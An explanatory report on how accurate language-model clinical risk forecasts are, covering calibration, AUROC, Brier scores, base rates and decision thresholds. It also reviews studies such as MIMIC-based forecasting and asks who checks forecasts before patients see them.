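# Clinical Risk Forecasts from Language Models: Safety Limits for Use by Patients without Expert Oversight

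## What is a clinical risk forecast, and who checks it?

A clinical risk forecast is a stated probability that a named health event will happen to a particular person within a stated time. Doctors have used such forecasts for decades, mostly from calculators that turn a few values, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, into a percentage. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now take a medical record, or a patient's own account of it, and give a probability of death, intubation or a heart attack. A forecast is patient-facing if it reaches a patient or carer without first passing through a health professional. Such a forecast lacks expert oversight, which means review by a qualified clinician who can change, withhold or explain it.

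Ruth, an invented patient, is 61, smokes, has high blood pressure and has never had heart disease. A new cholesterol result appears in her online record, and she asks a chatbot what it means. The chatbot replies that she has a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke within the next ten years. This is a forecast, and it has four parts: a person (Ruth), an event (heart attack or stroke), a time span (ten years) and a probability (12%). Without all four, nobody can check it later. "You are at raised risk of heart disease" gives no time span or probability, so nothing that later happens to Ruth could count against it.

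A diagnosis is a claim about the present. "You have an inherited cholesterol disorder" is already true or false when Ruth reads it, and a test can often settle which. Triage advice is about what to do and how soon, such as seeing a doctor this week or calling an ambulance now. Diagnosis, triage and forecasting are connected. For example, advice to wait until Monday assumes that the patient is unlikely to come to harm over the weekend. But a system that diagnoses well may still estimate future risks poorly, so a study of diagnosis or triage provides only indirect evidence about forecasts.

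Forecasts are also harder to check. If Ruth has a stroke at 64, that does not make her 12% forecast wrong, because 12 in every 100 people with that forecast are expected to have an event. Only comparing a group of forecasts with what happened to the people in it can show whether the forecasts are accurate.

### Where the number comes from

The oldest source is a fixed calculator, such as SCORE2 in Europe or the Pooled Cohort Equations in the United States. Researchers fitted the equations by following large groups of people and counting events. Ferreira Santos and Dores (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, call these tools deterministic because each applies a fixed regression equation to a set list of variables, so Ruth's values give the same percentage every time. Surveys cited in the paper found that fewer than half of physicians regularly use a validated cardiovascular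 calculator, and that unaided judgement underestimates the risk of nearly two-thirds of high-risk patients. The realistic alternative to a chatbot's figure is therefore often a doctor's unaided judgement.

A second source is a model trained on coded health records, in which each illness appears as a standard code with a date. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives Delphi-2M as an example. It is a transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots, but trained on disease histories instead of prose. Its developers used data from 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, to train it to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past history. They then tested it on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters. For Ruth, such a model could take account of old illnesses that SCORE2 has no input for. Delphi-2M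 can also generate possible future histories up to 20 years long, and Fan and colleagues warn that this makes it easier to produce trajectories that look plausible but are not clinically valid.

A general language model writes "about 12%" the way it writes everything else, by predicting the next likely word fragment. Its internal probabilities apply to those fragments, so if it gives "12" a 90% chance of coming next, that 90% doesn't measure Ruth's risk. Her figure may still be sensible, because the training text includes guidelines and studies of people like her, but rewording the question can change it. Based on evidence up to November 2025, Ferreira Santos and Dores judged language models unreliable for deterministic risk calculations.

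A chatbot with the right tools can also pass Ruth's values to a calculator and report the result. That percentage is as good as the calculator, provided the chatbot picked out the right blood pressure reading and Ruth resembles the people whose data researchers used to build the equation. Ruth would see the same "12%" if the chatbot had produced the number without the calculator.

### Discrimination and calibration

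Imagine that Ruth and four other patients each received a ten-year forecast, and that ten years have passed.

| Patient | Forecast | Heart attack or stroke? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 30% | yes | 0.4900 |
| Ruth | 12% | no | 0.0144 |
| Lena | 10% | yes | 0.8100 |
| Omar | 5% | no | 0.0025 |
| Pia | 4% | no | 0.0016 |

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank people who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person who does not, with a tie counting as half. Here, Tomas and Lena had an event and the other three patients did not, which makes six pairs. Tomas's forecast was higher than those of all three, while Lena's was higher than Omar's and Pia's but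 lower than Ruth's. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random forecasts would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If every forecast were doubled, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but Ruth would read 24% instead of 12%. Ranking may be enough for a clinic that wants to call in its riskiest patients first. Ruth sees only her own forecast, so she needs the number itself to be accurate.

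Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of people with a forecast of 20% should go on to have the event. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It is calculated by sorting the forecasts into bins, finding the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the people. Suppose 800 people have a forecast of 5%, and 56 of them (7%) have the event. Another 200 have a forecast of 30%, and 40 of them (20%) have the event. The gaps are 2 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036.

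Everyone in the high-risk bin read a figure 50% higher than the true rate, which is easy to miss when the calibration error is only 3.6 points. These people are also the most likely to act on what they read. A program could even have a calibration error of zero without being able to tell any two patients apart (an AUROC of 0.5). It would only have to answer "9.6%" for everyone, since that is the event rate across all 1,000 people.

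The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between each person's forecast and outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The five patients above average 0.264. Giving all five the group's actual rate of 40% would have scored 0.24, so on this measure forecasts with a respectable AUROC did worse than a forecast with no individual information, because they were far too low. Five people are too few to judge a real system, but the comparison with a constant forecast matters at any sample size because the score shrinks when events are rare. If 1% of people have the event, forecasting 1% for everyone scores 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't show who is at higher risk.

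### Why most alarms are false when the event is rare

Software often turns a forecast into an alarm, such as "seek care", when the probability passes a decision threshold, the level above which acting is better than waiting. The result can be a false positive, where someone who will not have the event gets an alarm, or a false negative, where someone who will have it gets a "low risk" message or no message at all, and is falsely reassured.

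The balance between missed events and false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole group. Ruth's 12% risk over ten years is a little over 1% a year. Suppose a program forecasts heart attack or stroke within one year for 10,000 people like her. It raises an alarm for 80% of those who will have an event and a false alarm for 10% of the rest. The program could also run, with the same error rates, on 10,000 much sicker people.

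| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have the event | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 1,600 |
| Missed events (false negatives) | 20 | 400 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 990 | 800 |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 93% | 33% |

In Ruth's group, more than nine in ten alarms are false because 9,900 people will stay well, and any of them could get a false alarm. If a developer tests a tool on hospital patients and then offers it to the public, where fewer people will become ill, a larger share of its alarms will be false even if its error rates stay the same, which they may not.

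### Four arrangements of oversight

Suppose that a model has produced the 12% for Ruth. Who looks at it before she does?

Ruth's doctor may see the forecast first, compare it with everything else in the record, and tell her what seems right, which may not include the number. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, is taking this clinician-first approach as it adds ChatGPT to its software, where clinicians will use it to search the record, review histories and prepare for appointments, according to TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data*.

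Alternatively, the software drafts a message to Ruth, and a clinician approves it before it goes out. The clinician's job is narrower here, since the wording and the number already exist and the easiest course is to accept them. Daily Tribune's *mWell upgrades health app with AI, patient care tools* (2026) reports a similar step in mWell, a Philippine health app, where physicians must review and approve each AI-drafted clinical note, though the step doesn't cover messages to patients. Whether reviewers catch errors is an empirical question, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is a reason to doubt that they do.

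A clinician may also audit a sample of forecasts afterwards. Suppose Ruth gets her forecast immediately and a clinician reads 2% of past outputs each month. On average, the audit would miss 98 of every 100 wrong forecasts and catch the other two only after patients had read them. An audit can lead to a fix that protects later patients, but for Ruth it is not expert oversight in the sense defined above, because nobody can change or withhold what she has already seen.

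Finally, the forecast may go unchecked, as is usually the case with consumer chatbots. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes hundreds of physicians who helped write test scenarios and scoring rubrics, and others who tried the product extensively before release. This work concerns the product's general behavior, and OpenAI describes no step at which a clinician reads an individual answer before the user does.

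At least one public programme is working towards more autonomous AI. In June 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, chose teams for ADVOCATE, a three-year effort to build the first autonomous AI agent for heart patients to be authorized by the Food and Drug Administration. Shroff (2026) reports in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* that the agent is meant to provide specialty care around the clock.

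### How patients now meet these outputs

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from late June 2026. In the survey, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to find out what is causing symptoms, which is diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is close to triage. Twenty percent use them to understand a lab result, which is Ruth's reason. None of the eight reasons was learning one's future risk, so the survey doesn't show how many people ask for forecasts.

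KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) similarly found that 32% had done so in the past year. Habitual use is much rarer. In an earlier Pew survey from October 2025, reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*, 7% used chatbots for health information often or extremely often and 59% never did. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 were users, but only 17% of those aged 65 and over. Heart attacks and strokes mostly affect the older group, so the people who ask will tend to have low base rates, at which false alarms outnumber correct ones.

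The evidence on what users do next is weaker. In a survey that Talker Research ran for the telehealth company MD Live, 63% of AI users said they had followed AI health advice without first confirming it with a professional, according to Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*. MD Live sells appointments with doctors, so the figure deserves some caution.

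In 2026, chatbots gained access to patients' records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate health space on January 7, at first for a limited group. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and a Health AI assistant from Amazon One Medical followed within weeks. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) notes that Amazon's assistant automatically connects patients to clinical care if they show urgent symptoms. Passing a case from software to a human in this way is called escalation, and it depends on the software recognising the urgency.

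On July 23, OpenAI began opening Health in ChatGPT to all logged-in US users aged 18 and over, including those on the free plan. Users can connect Apple Health and medical records from supported hospital systems, and ChatGPT can then use that information in any conversation, with the user's permission. OpenAI made the change after finding that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. OpenAI says more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week, but no outside body has audited that figure.

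OpenAI presents the feature as "supporting, not replacing" medical care, and its examples, such as comparing a new result with earlier ones, do not include forecasting an event. Ruth could still ask for a forecast, and her connected record might well contain most of the data SCORE2 requires. The record might also contain mistakes. OpenAI warns that it may still list a medication that the patient has stopped taking.

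Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health reached Android phones and the desktop app in November, still for US adults only, and that OpenAI says it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. Sada Elbalad's *ChatGPT Health يصل إلى أندرويد والكمبيوتر.. إليك أبرز المزايا والقيود* describes Dots, a companion feature for Pro subscribers that can remind users about preventive care based on their connected records. A feature like that could send Ruth a prompt about her heart without her having asked anything. In the same month, athenahealth, another supplier of electronic records, let US patients on Claude's paid Pro and Max plans connect their records to Claude.

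Apple has been more cautious and released its health chatbot as a research study on November 15, with answers that cite peer-reviewed sources. It hopes for up to 200,000 American participants over more than twelve months, according to JawaPos's *Apple Uji Coba Chatbot AI untuk Jawab Pertanyaan Kesehatan, Gandeng OpenEvidence* (2026). ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) lists the study's aims as evaluating trust, understanding, helpfulness and how much the answers help patients deal with their doctors. Checking a forecast like Ruth's would instead require a record of which participants later had the event.

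## How accurate are language-model forecasts?

Researchers can use existing hospital records to check forecasts against outcomes, because staff write notes throughout a stay and many outcomes occur within days. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) used old notes both to train a language model to forecast and to test its forecasts.

### Turning old notes into forecasts

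The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research collection of intensive-care records from one hospital in Boston. For each admission, the researchers sorted the notes by time and picked a random moment before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, received only the notes from before that moment and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need a breathing tube, receive a blood transfusion or die in the hospital. In a separate step, Gemini used the later notes to label each question yes or no. The researchers dropped any question that could not be answered from the later notes.

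One invented example is a patient with severe pneumonia and worsening oxygen needs. After 48 hours the patient has no breathing tube, and the question is whether they will need one during this admission. The forecasting model gets the question and the first 48 hours of notes, and must output a probability. Notes from the following night record that doctors put a tube in, so the label is yes. The forecast covers the time until discharge, which could be two days for one patient and three weeks for another.

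This gave 6,900 questions from 702 admissions, and the answer was yes for about a quarter of them. The test set had 500 of the questions and the training set had the other 6,400, with no patient in both.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt. Turtel and colleagues left the model itself unchanged and trained a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter. For each question the model produced four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability *p*, and each earned a reward called the log score:

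*r* = *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 90% receives −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% receives −0.51 or −0.92, so the penalty for a wrong forecast is larger when the model is more confident.

The log score also gives the highest average reward when the model forecasts the true probability. If the model forecasts *p* and the true chance is *q*, the average reward is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its derivative with respect to *p*, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when *p* = *q*, where the reward is highest. Rewarding the model for correct yes-or-no answers would not favor the true probability, since forecasts of 51% and 99% would receive the same reward.

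### What the scores amount to

| | Log score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 24.8% | −0.589 | 0.1996 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | −0.586 | 0.1994 | 0.1269 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5 | −0.464 | 0.1457 | 0.0422 | 0.795 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | −0.459 | 0.1453 | 0.0398 | 0.799 |

Training cut the model's calibration error by more than two-thirds and improved its ranking, but the untrained model's forecasts were very poor. Its Brier score was almost the same as that of a program that answers every question with 24.8%, the share of yes answers in the training set. The constant program's two scores imply that the answer was yes for 27.4% of the test questions. A program that always answered 27.4% would have scored 0.1989, slightly better than the untrained model. The untrained model could rank patients to some extent (AUROC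 0.699), but its percentages were inaccurate enough to cancel that benefit.

GPT-5 had no special training for this task and did almost as well as the trained model, so a general model does not always give poor percentages when simply asked for a number. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much. Turtel and colleagues also examined the 50 questions, a tenth of the test, to which each model gave its highest forecasts. The answer was yes 3.07 times as often as in the whole test for the trained model's 50 questions and 2.99 times as often for GPT-5's, which works out at 42 and 41 yes answers.

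The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its 500 questions provide less evidence than 500 independent tests would. They cover only about 50 admissions, at almost ten questions each, and a single unexpected collapse can change the answers to most of the questions about that patient.

The labels are another weak point because Gemini both wrote the questions and decided the answers, so any mistake it made in reading the later notes was treated as correct. The paper lists this among its limitations and calls for more rigorous audits. Gemini also compared 50 pairs of explanations and preferred the trained model's in 84% of cases, but a better explanation can accompany a less accurate forecast. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for either of its models, which might have included MIMIC-III.

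The study did not test clinicians or standard risk scores on the same questions. Answering some of the questions, such as whether a patient will start a drug, partly means predicting what the doctors will do. All three authors have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the method. However, they call the model a demonstration rather than a deployable clinical product.

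*Future Querying* (Willems, Butterworth and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from a similar method. It used MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same hospital, to build 164,911 questions about 9,733 patients. It excluded questions whose answers were obvious from the earlier notes, a filter that Turtel and colleagues do not describe. Of the many general models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 answered more than half of the questions correctly, and only just. Three small models reached between 43% and 46% after training on the task. The questions were open-ended, so 50% is much better than guessing, and some of the outcomes were probably unpredictable for anyone. But the models gave answers without probabilities, so the study cannot show whether they would have assigned lower probabilities to the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

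### Against specialists and existing scores

Doing better than a forecast that gives every patient the same risk is a weak test. A patient would want to know whether the model's forecast is as good as a specialist's, or as good as a score the hospital already uses.

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. In the two weeks after a burst aneurysm bleeds around the brain, some patients lose blood flow to part of the brain, a complication called delayed cerebral ischemia. The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Thinking, the records of 216 patients who had had such a bleed and been treated at a hospital in Antalya, Türkiye, and asked for each patient's risk. Two intensive-care specialists judged the same data. ChatGPT and the specialists each made three forecasts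 per patient, first with data from day 1, then with day 3 added, then with day 5. A separate panel, which did not know the forecasts, found that 60 patients had the complication and 141 did not, and could not decide about 15.

ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.703, 0.709 and 0.747 at the three stages, while the specialists' ranged from 0.712 to 0.764. Three standard severity scores, which use only information from admission, had AUROCs of 0.671, 0.683 and 0.716. ChatGPT therefore ranked patients about as well as experienced specialists, but had no statistically significant advantage over the best severity score.

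Ay and colleagues concluded that the model was "non-inferior" to the specialists, using a margin set in advance that allowed its AUROC to be up to 0.10 lower. That margin is generous, because the best specialist scored only 0.26 above chance. The format also favored ChatGPT, which gave exact percentages while the specialists chose one of four broad bands. Broad bands create ties between patients, which can lower an AUROC. When the researchers sorted ChatGPT's percentages into the same four bands, its day 1 AUROC fell to 0.666 and no longer met the non-inferiority criterion.

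Accuracy appeared to improve with more data because 16 of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication by day 5, so the later data partly described the event that the model was meant to forecast. Without those patients, the AUROC barely changed as more data were added (0.706, 0.700 and 0.710).

Such leakage is easy to miss. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasting type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. The official diagnosis date disagreed with the notes for about 25% of the diabetic patients in one hospital's records and 44% in MIMIC-IV. If a note already mentions diabetes, a model can read the diagnosis instead of predicting it, so the researchers removed notes that revealed the diagnosis before training. The paper also cites a widely used sepsis model that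 often raised its alarm only after clinicians had written down their own suspicion.

ChatGPT's percentages in the Antalya study were reasonably calibrated, though somewhat too high at the last stage. Its Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.183 and 0.189. Predicting the actual rate, 29.9%, for every patient would have scored 0.210, so ChatGPT's individual forecasts lowered the score by only 10% to 13%.

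ChatGPT gave false reassurance less often than the specialists did. Of the 60 patients who went on to have the complication, it rated 7, 3 and 2 as low risk at the three stages, while the specialists' counts ranged from 7 to 14. This was because it rated fewer patients as low risk overall. Among patients who never had the complication, it gave a low rating 30.5% of the time, compared with about 53% for the specialists. This caution leads to extra scans and monitoring in intensive care, and would lead to extra worry and doctor's visits for patients at home.

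ChatGPT also stated how confident it was in each forecast, but its confidence was almost useless for telling right forecasts from wrong ones. It averaged about 74% when the forecast was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of high-confidence forecasts were wrong. Repeated runs differed by an average of only 3.9 percentage points, but getting nearly the same number each time doesn't show a patient that the forecast is accurate.

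Models that use coded records instead of prose have been held to tougher comparisons on the kind of risk that Ruth, the patient with the 12% forecast, asked about. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared Delphi-2M, a model of more than 1,000 diseases, with tools already in clinical use. Delphi-2M was about as accurate as standard risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and more accurate than those for death. For diabetes, it was less accurate than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar. Delphi-2M would therefore give Ruth forecasts for many more diseases, but probably not a better forecast of her heart attack risk than a standard risk calculator.

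Delphi-2M's average AUROC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Its predicted rates closely matched the observed numbers of cases within five-year age brackets. Its simulated life histories are much less reliable as forecasts for one person. On average, 17% of the diagnoses predicted for the first simulated year were correct, and less than 14% were correct after 20 years. Predictions based only on age and sex are correct 12% to 13% of the time.

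*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a similar but far larger model from Epic, Microsoft and Yale, trained on the records of 118 million patients. To make a forecast, Comet simulates many continuations of a patient's record, event by event, and calculates the share that include the outcome in question. On 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models trained for each task separately. But for patients starting or changing treatment for high cholesterol, a situation close to Ruth's, Comet did worse than the specialized models on every diagnosis tested, including heart attack and stroke. The researchers do not know why.

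Counting simulated futures is also imprecise when the event is rare. Waxler and colleagues report good calibration for the number of medical visits in the next year, using 25 simulations per patient. With 25 simulations, the estimated probability of an event can only be a multiple of 4%. If a patient's true risk is 1%, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 futures contains the event, and the forecast would then be zero. More simulations would reduce the problem but take more computing.

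A model that is better at ranking patients by risk doesn't necessarily give more accurate percentages either. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a transformer that followed cancer patients' laboratory results over time ranked them by risk better than two simpler models did. After the researchers recalibrated all three, the simpler models' percentages were as well calibrated as the transformer's. Most research on simulating patients' futures is at an early stage. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records for their review and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, a model that learns how a patient's state changes over time. They judged most of the current work to be retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

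### New hospitals and new people

External validation means testing a model on people from outside the group that supplied its training data. It matters a great deal for consumer chatbots because their users can come from anywhere.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained a language model, Lang1, on records from NYU Langone Health in New York and ordinary web text. They then trained it further on five tasks. Three were to forecast readmission within 30 days, death in the hospital and length of stay. The fourth, scoring a patient's existing illnesses, is closer to diagnosis. The fifth was to predict whether an insurer would refuse a claim.

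The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1, small by current standards, averaged an AUROC of 0.852 on notes from 2024, which were newer than any of its training data. General models without extra training did much worse. GPT-4o averaged 0.595, although the researchers could only estimate its probabilities from its choices over ten attempts. DeepSeek R1 scored between 0.604 and 0.711 on four tasks but 0.942 on death, close to Lang1's 0.959. The researchers suspect that the medical literature describes the signs of approaching death well enough for a general model to have learned them.

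Both general models are old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a model that forecasts death very well can forecast readmission poorly, and the patient would see an equally precise percentage in both cases.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Lang1 on readmissions in MIMIC-III, the Boston collection. The version trained on New York readmissions had an AUROC only 1.2 percentage points below that of the version trained on Boston's own. Its ranking of patients therefore held up well in a second hospital, but its percentages may not have. About 11% of the New York patients returned within 30 days, compared with 6% in the Boston data, so a model that kept forecasting New York's average in Boston would overstate the risk almost twofold. Such a model would understate the risk of death, since fewer than 2% of the New York patients died in the hospital, compared with 10.55% of the Boston sample.

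*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested a random forest, a conventional machine-learning method, that forecast which people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's disease. The test used volunteers who had joined the same research program years after the original group, and the share who developed the disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The AUROC held up, but the calibration slope was 2.06.

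The calibration slope shows whether forecasts are spread out by the right amount. Researchers convert each forecast to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fit a line relating these values to the log-odds of the actual outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the middle. With a slope of 2.06 and no other error, the event would happen to about 85% of people given a 70% forecast and about 15% of people given a 30% forecast.

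In this case a simple correction was enough. The researchers fitted a correction curve to half of the new volunteers (205 people), and on the other half the slope was then statistically compatible with 1. A more flexible correction fitted to the same people overshot badly and gave a slope of 0.14. Both corrections required knowing what had happened to those 205 people, so the maker of a consumer chatbot would have to collect such outcomes from its own users first.

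Forecasts can also fail completely on new people. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviors. An app took a screenshot every five seconds while they used their phones, and they answered short surveys several times a day. The researchers trained models that process both images and text to predict whether a person would report suicidal thoughts in a survey, using screenshots from the two hours before it. The forecast covers two hours at most, so it comes close to detecting a present state.

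The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 when it was trained on the first 70% of each person's surveys and tested on the rest. When it was tested on people who were not in the training data, its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing. Replacing every forecast with that person's average forecast, which removed all information about changes from hour to hour, raised the first AUROC slightly, from 0.83 to 0.86. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from identifying which participants often had suicidal thoughts, which helps explain the drop on new people. Within a single person, its median AUROC for distinguishing worse moments from better ones was 0.70. The test on new people used only about 35 participants for training, so a larger study might find patterns that carry over. Until one does, the result is discouraging for any service that gives a forecast to someone on their first visit.

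Even for familiar people, the percentages were far off. The calibration slope was 4.89 in the study's results (its discussion gives 4.71). With that slope and no other error, about 88% of people given a 60% risk would have the event. Recalibration barely helped, leaving the slope at 4.74. Jacobucci and colleagues therefore recommend using the outputs only to rank risk, with a clinician reviewing them before anyone acts on them.

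### Right on average, wrong for both groups

A forecast can pass an overall calibration test and still mislead everyone who receives it. Suppose a program gives 1,000 people a risk estimate of 20%. If they belong to two groups, one with a true rate above 20% and the other below it, the estimate can match the overall rate but be wrong for both groups.

| | People | Forecast | True rate | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
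| Larger group | 800 | 20% | 15% | 120 |
| Smaller group | 200 | 20% | 40% | 80 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 200 |

Of the 1,000 people, 200 have the event, exactly as forecast, so the expected calibration error is zero. But the forecast is 5 percentage points too high for the larger group and 20 points too low for the smaller one. If a preventive drug is worth taking above a risk of 30%, all 200 people in the smaller group should take it, but none of them would if they relied on the forecast. If the threshold is 18%, relying on the forecast would lead the 800 people in the larger group to take a drug they would be better off without.

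The problem barely changes the Brier score, which is 0.16 for the forecasts in the table and would be 0.15 if each forecast equaled the group's true rate. The mistake becomes obvious only when someone calculates calibration for each group separately, which requires knowing which groups to check and having enough people in each.

Most of the language-model tests are too small to measure accuracy within groups of patients. In a test of about 50 admissions, such as the one by Turtel and colleagues, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would account for about five. Jacobucci and colleagues say that they had far too few participants to compare demographic groups, and about 85% of them were white. Jiang and colleagues had enough data to break down Lang1's readmission forecasts by age, sex, race and other characteristics. The model did better than chance in every group, with moderate differences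 between them. This suggests that the model did not fail grossly in any group, but it does not show whether the percentages were right for each one.

Chaturvedi and colleagues compared demographic groups more directly in their diabetes study. Systems based on large language models were inconsistent across groups, even when given patients' demographic details. A smaller network, designed to follow the order of events in a patient's notes, was generally fairer without those details. But half of the test patients had diabetes, because the researchers matched each of them with a similar patient who did not. This design allows a fair comparison between systems, but it cannot show whether a forecast of 20% would be accurate for any of these groups in an ordinary clinic, where far fewer patients are about to be diagnosed.

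## How can a good forecast lead to a bad decision?

A patient needs more than a forecast to decide what to do. Suppose Ruth, the 61-year-old smoker, has had mild chest pressure since lunch. She asks a chatbot how likely she is to have a heart attack in the next two days, and it answers 4%. Whether she should go to the emergency department tonight depends on that probability and on how much she would lose by going needlessly or by wrongly staying at home.

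### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that Ruth will have a heart attack if she stays at home. If she goes in needlessly, she loses an evening, some money and some sleep, a cost of *H*. If she goes in and would otherwise have had a heart attack, early treatment gives her a benefit of *B*. Compared with staying at home, the average result of going is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

This is positive when *p* is greater than her decision threshold, *H*/(*H* + *B*). *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. Only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters, so Ruth just needs to judge how many wasted evenings she would accept in exchange for early treatment of one heart attack.

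If *B* is 20 times *H*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The chatbot's 4% is below that, so Ruth stays at home. But if her true risk is 8%, going in would have had an expected net benefit of 0.08 × 20 − 0.92 = 0.68 in units of *H*. Her reasoning was correct, but the forecast was too low, so she made the wrong choice. If 1,000 people in her position stayed at home, 920 would each save an evening, but 80 would have a heart attack without early treatment.

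Ruth's forecast was only 4 percentage points too low, but it fell on the wrong side of her 4.8% threshold. Suppose a chatbot gives a tenth of its users a risk of 4% when their true risk is 8%, and gives everyone else the exact figure. Its expected calibration error is only 0.004, but everyone in that tenth who shares Ruth's threshold makes the wrong choice. Another chatbot might give all its users a risk of 50% when their true risk is 40%. Its calibration error is 25 times as large, but both figures are far above 4.8%, so the error changes no decisions at that threshold. The best model in the test by Turtel and colleagues had an average error of about 4 points, and we can't tell from that average whether the errors fell near anyone's threshold.

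### Whose costs?

The threshold also varies between patients. A man with the same symptoms as Ruth might live three hours from the nearest hospital, have nobody to look after his children and lose a day's pay by going. If his *H* is five times hers and his *B* is the same, his threshold is 5/25, or 20%. Given an accurate forecast of 8% for both of them, Ruth should go to the hospital and he should wait. A frail patient who would refuse most of the treatments on offer has a smaller *B*, and therefore a higher threshold.

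A chatbot that says "you can safely wait until Monday" has applied some threshold. If it never asked about distance, money, children or treatment preferences, it applied the same threshold to Ruth and to the man, and neither can see what it was.

Patients could try stating in the prompt how bad a missed case would be for them compared with a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested whether language models can use such information. They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1. The models read the details of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset and rated each woman's risk of developing the disease as high or low. The dataset records who developed diabetes within five years, so this was a forecasting task, though the models gave labels instead of probabilities. The prompts gave 11 ratios, from a missed case being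 20 times as bad as a false alarm to its being one-twentieth as bad. The researchers worded this comparison in three ways.

The formula gives thresholds of 4.8% and 95.2% for the most extreme ratios. A model that accounted correctly for the harm of each error would move further toward "high" as missed cases became more harmful, and further toward "low" as false alarms did. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording met both conditions, namely the two larger models with the original wording. Both models failed when the researchers paraphrased it. With one paraphrase, the larger Qwen model moved toward "low" as missed cases became more harmful.

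The models had the necessary information but mostly failed to combine it. The researchers could recover from the models' internal activations which kind of error the prompt had described as worse. They could also rank the women by risk about as well as conventional prediction methods do, with an AUROC of up to 0.83.

When the prompt didn't mention costs, each model still drew the line somewhere:

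| Model | Missed, per 100 women who developed diabetes | False alarms, per 100 women who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, smaller | 2 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5, larger | 5 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1, smaller | 12 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1, larger | 7 | 53 |

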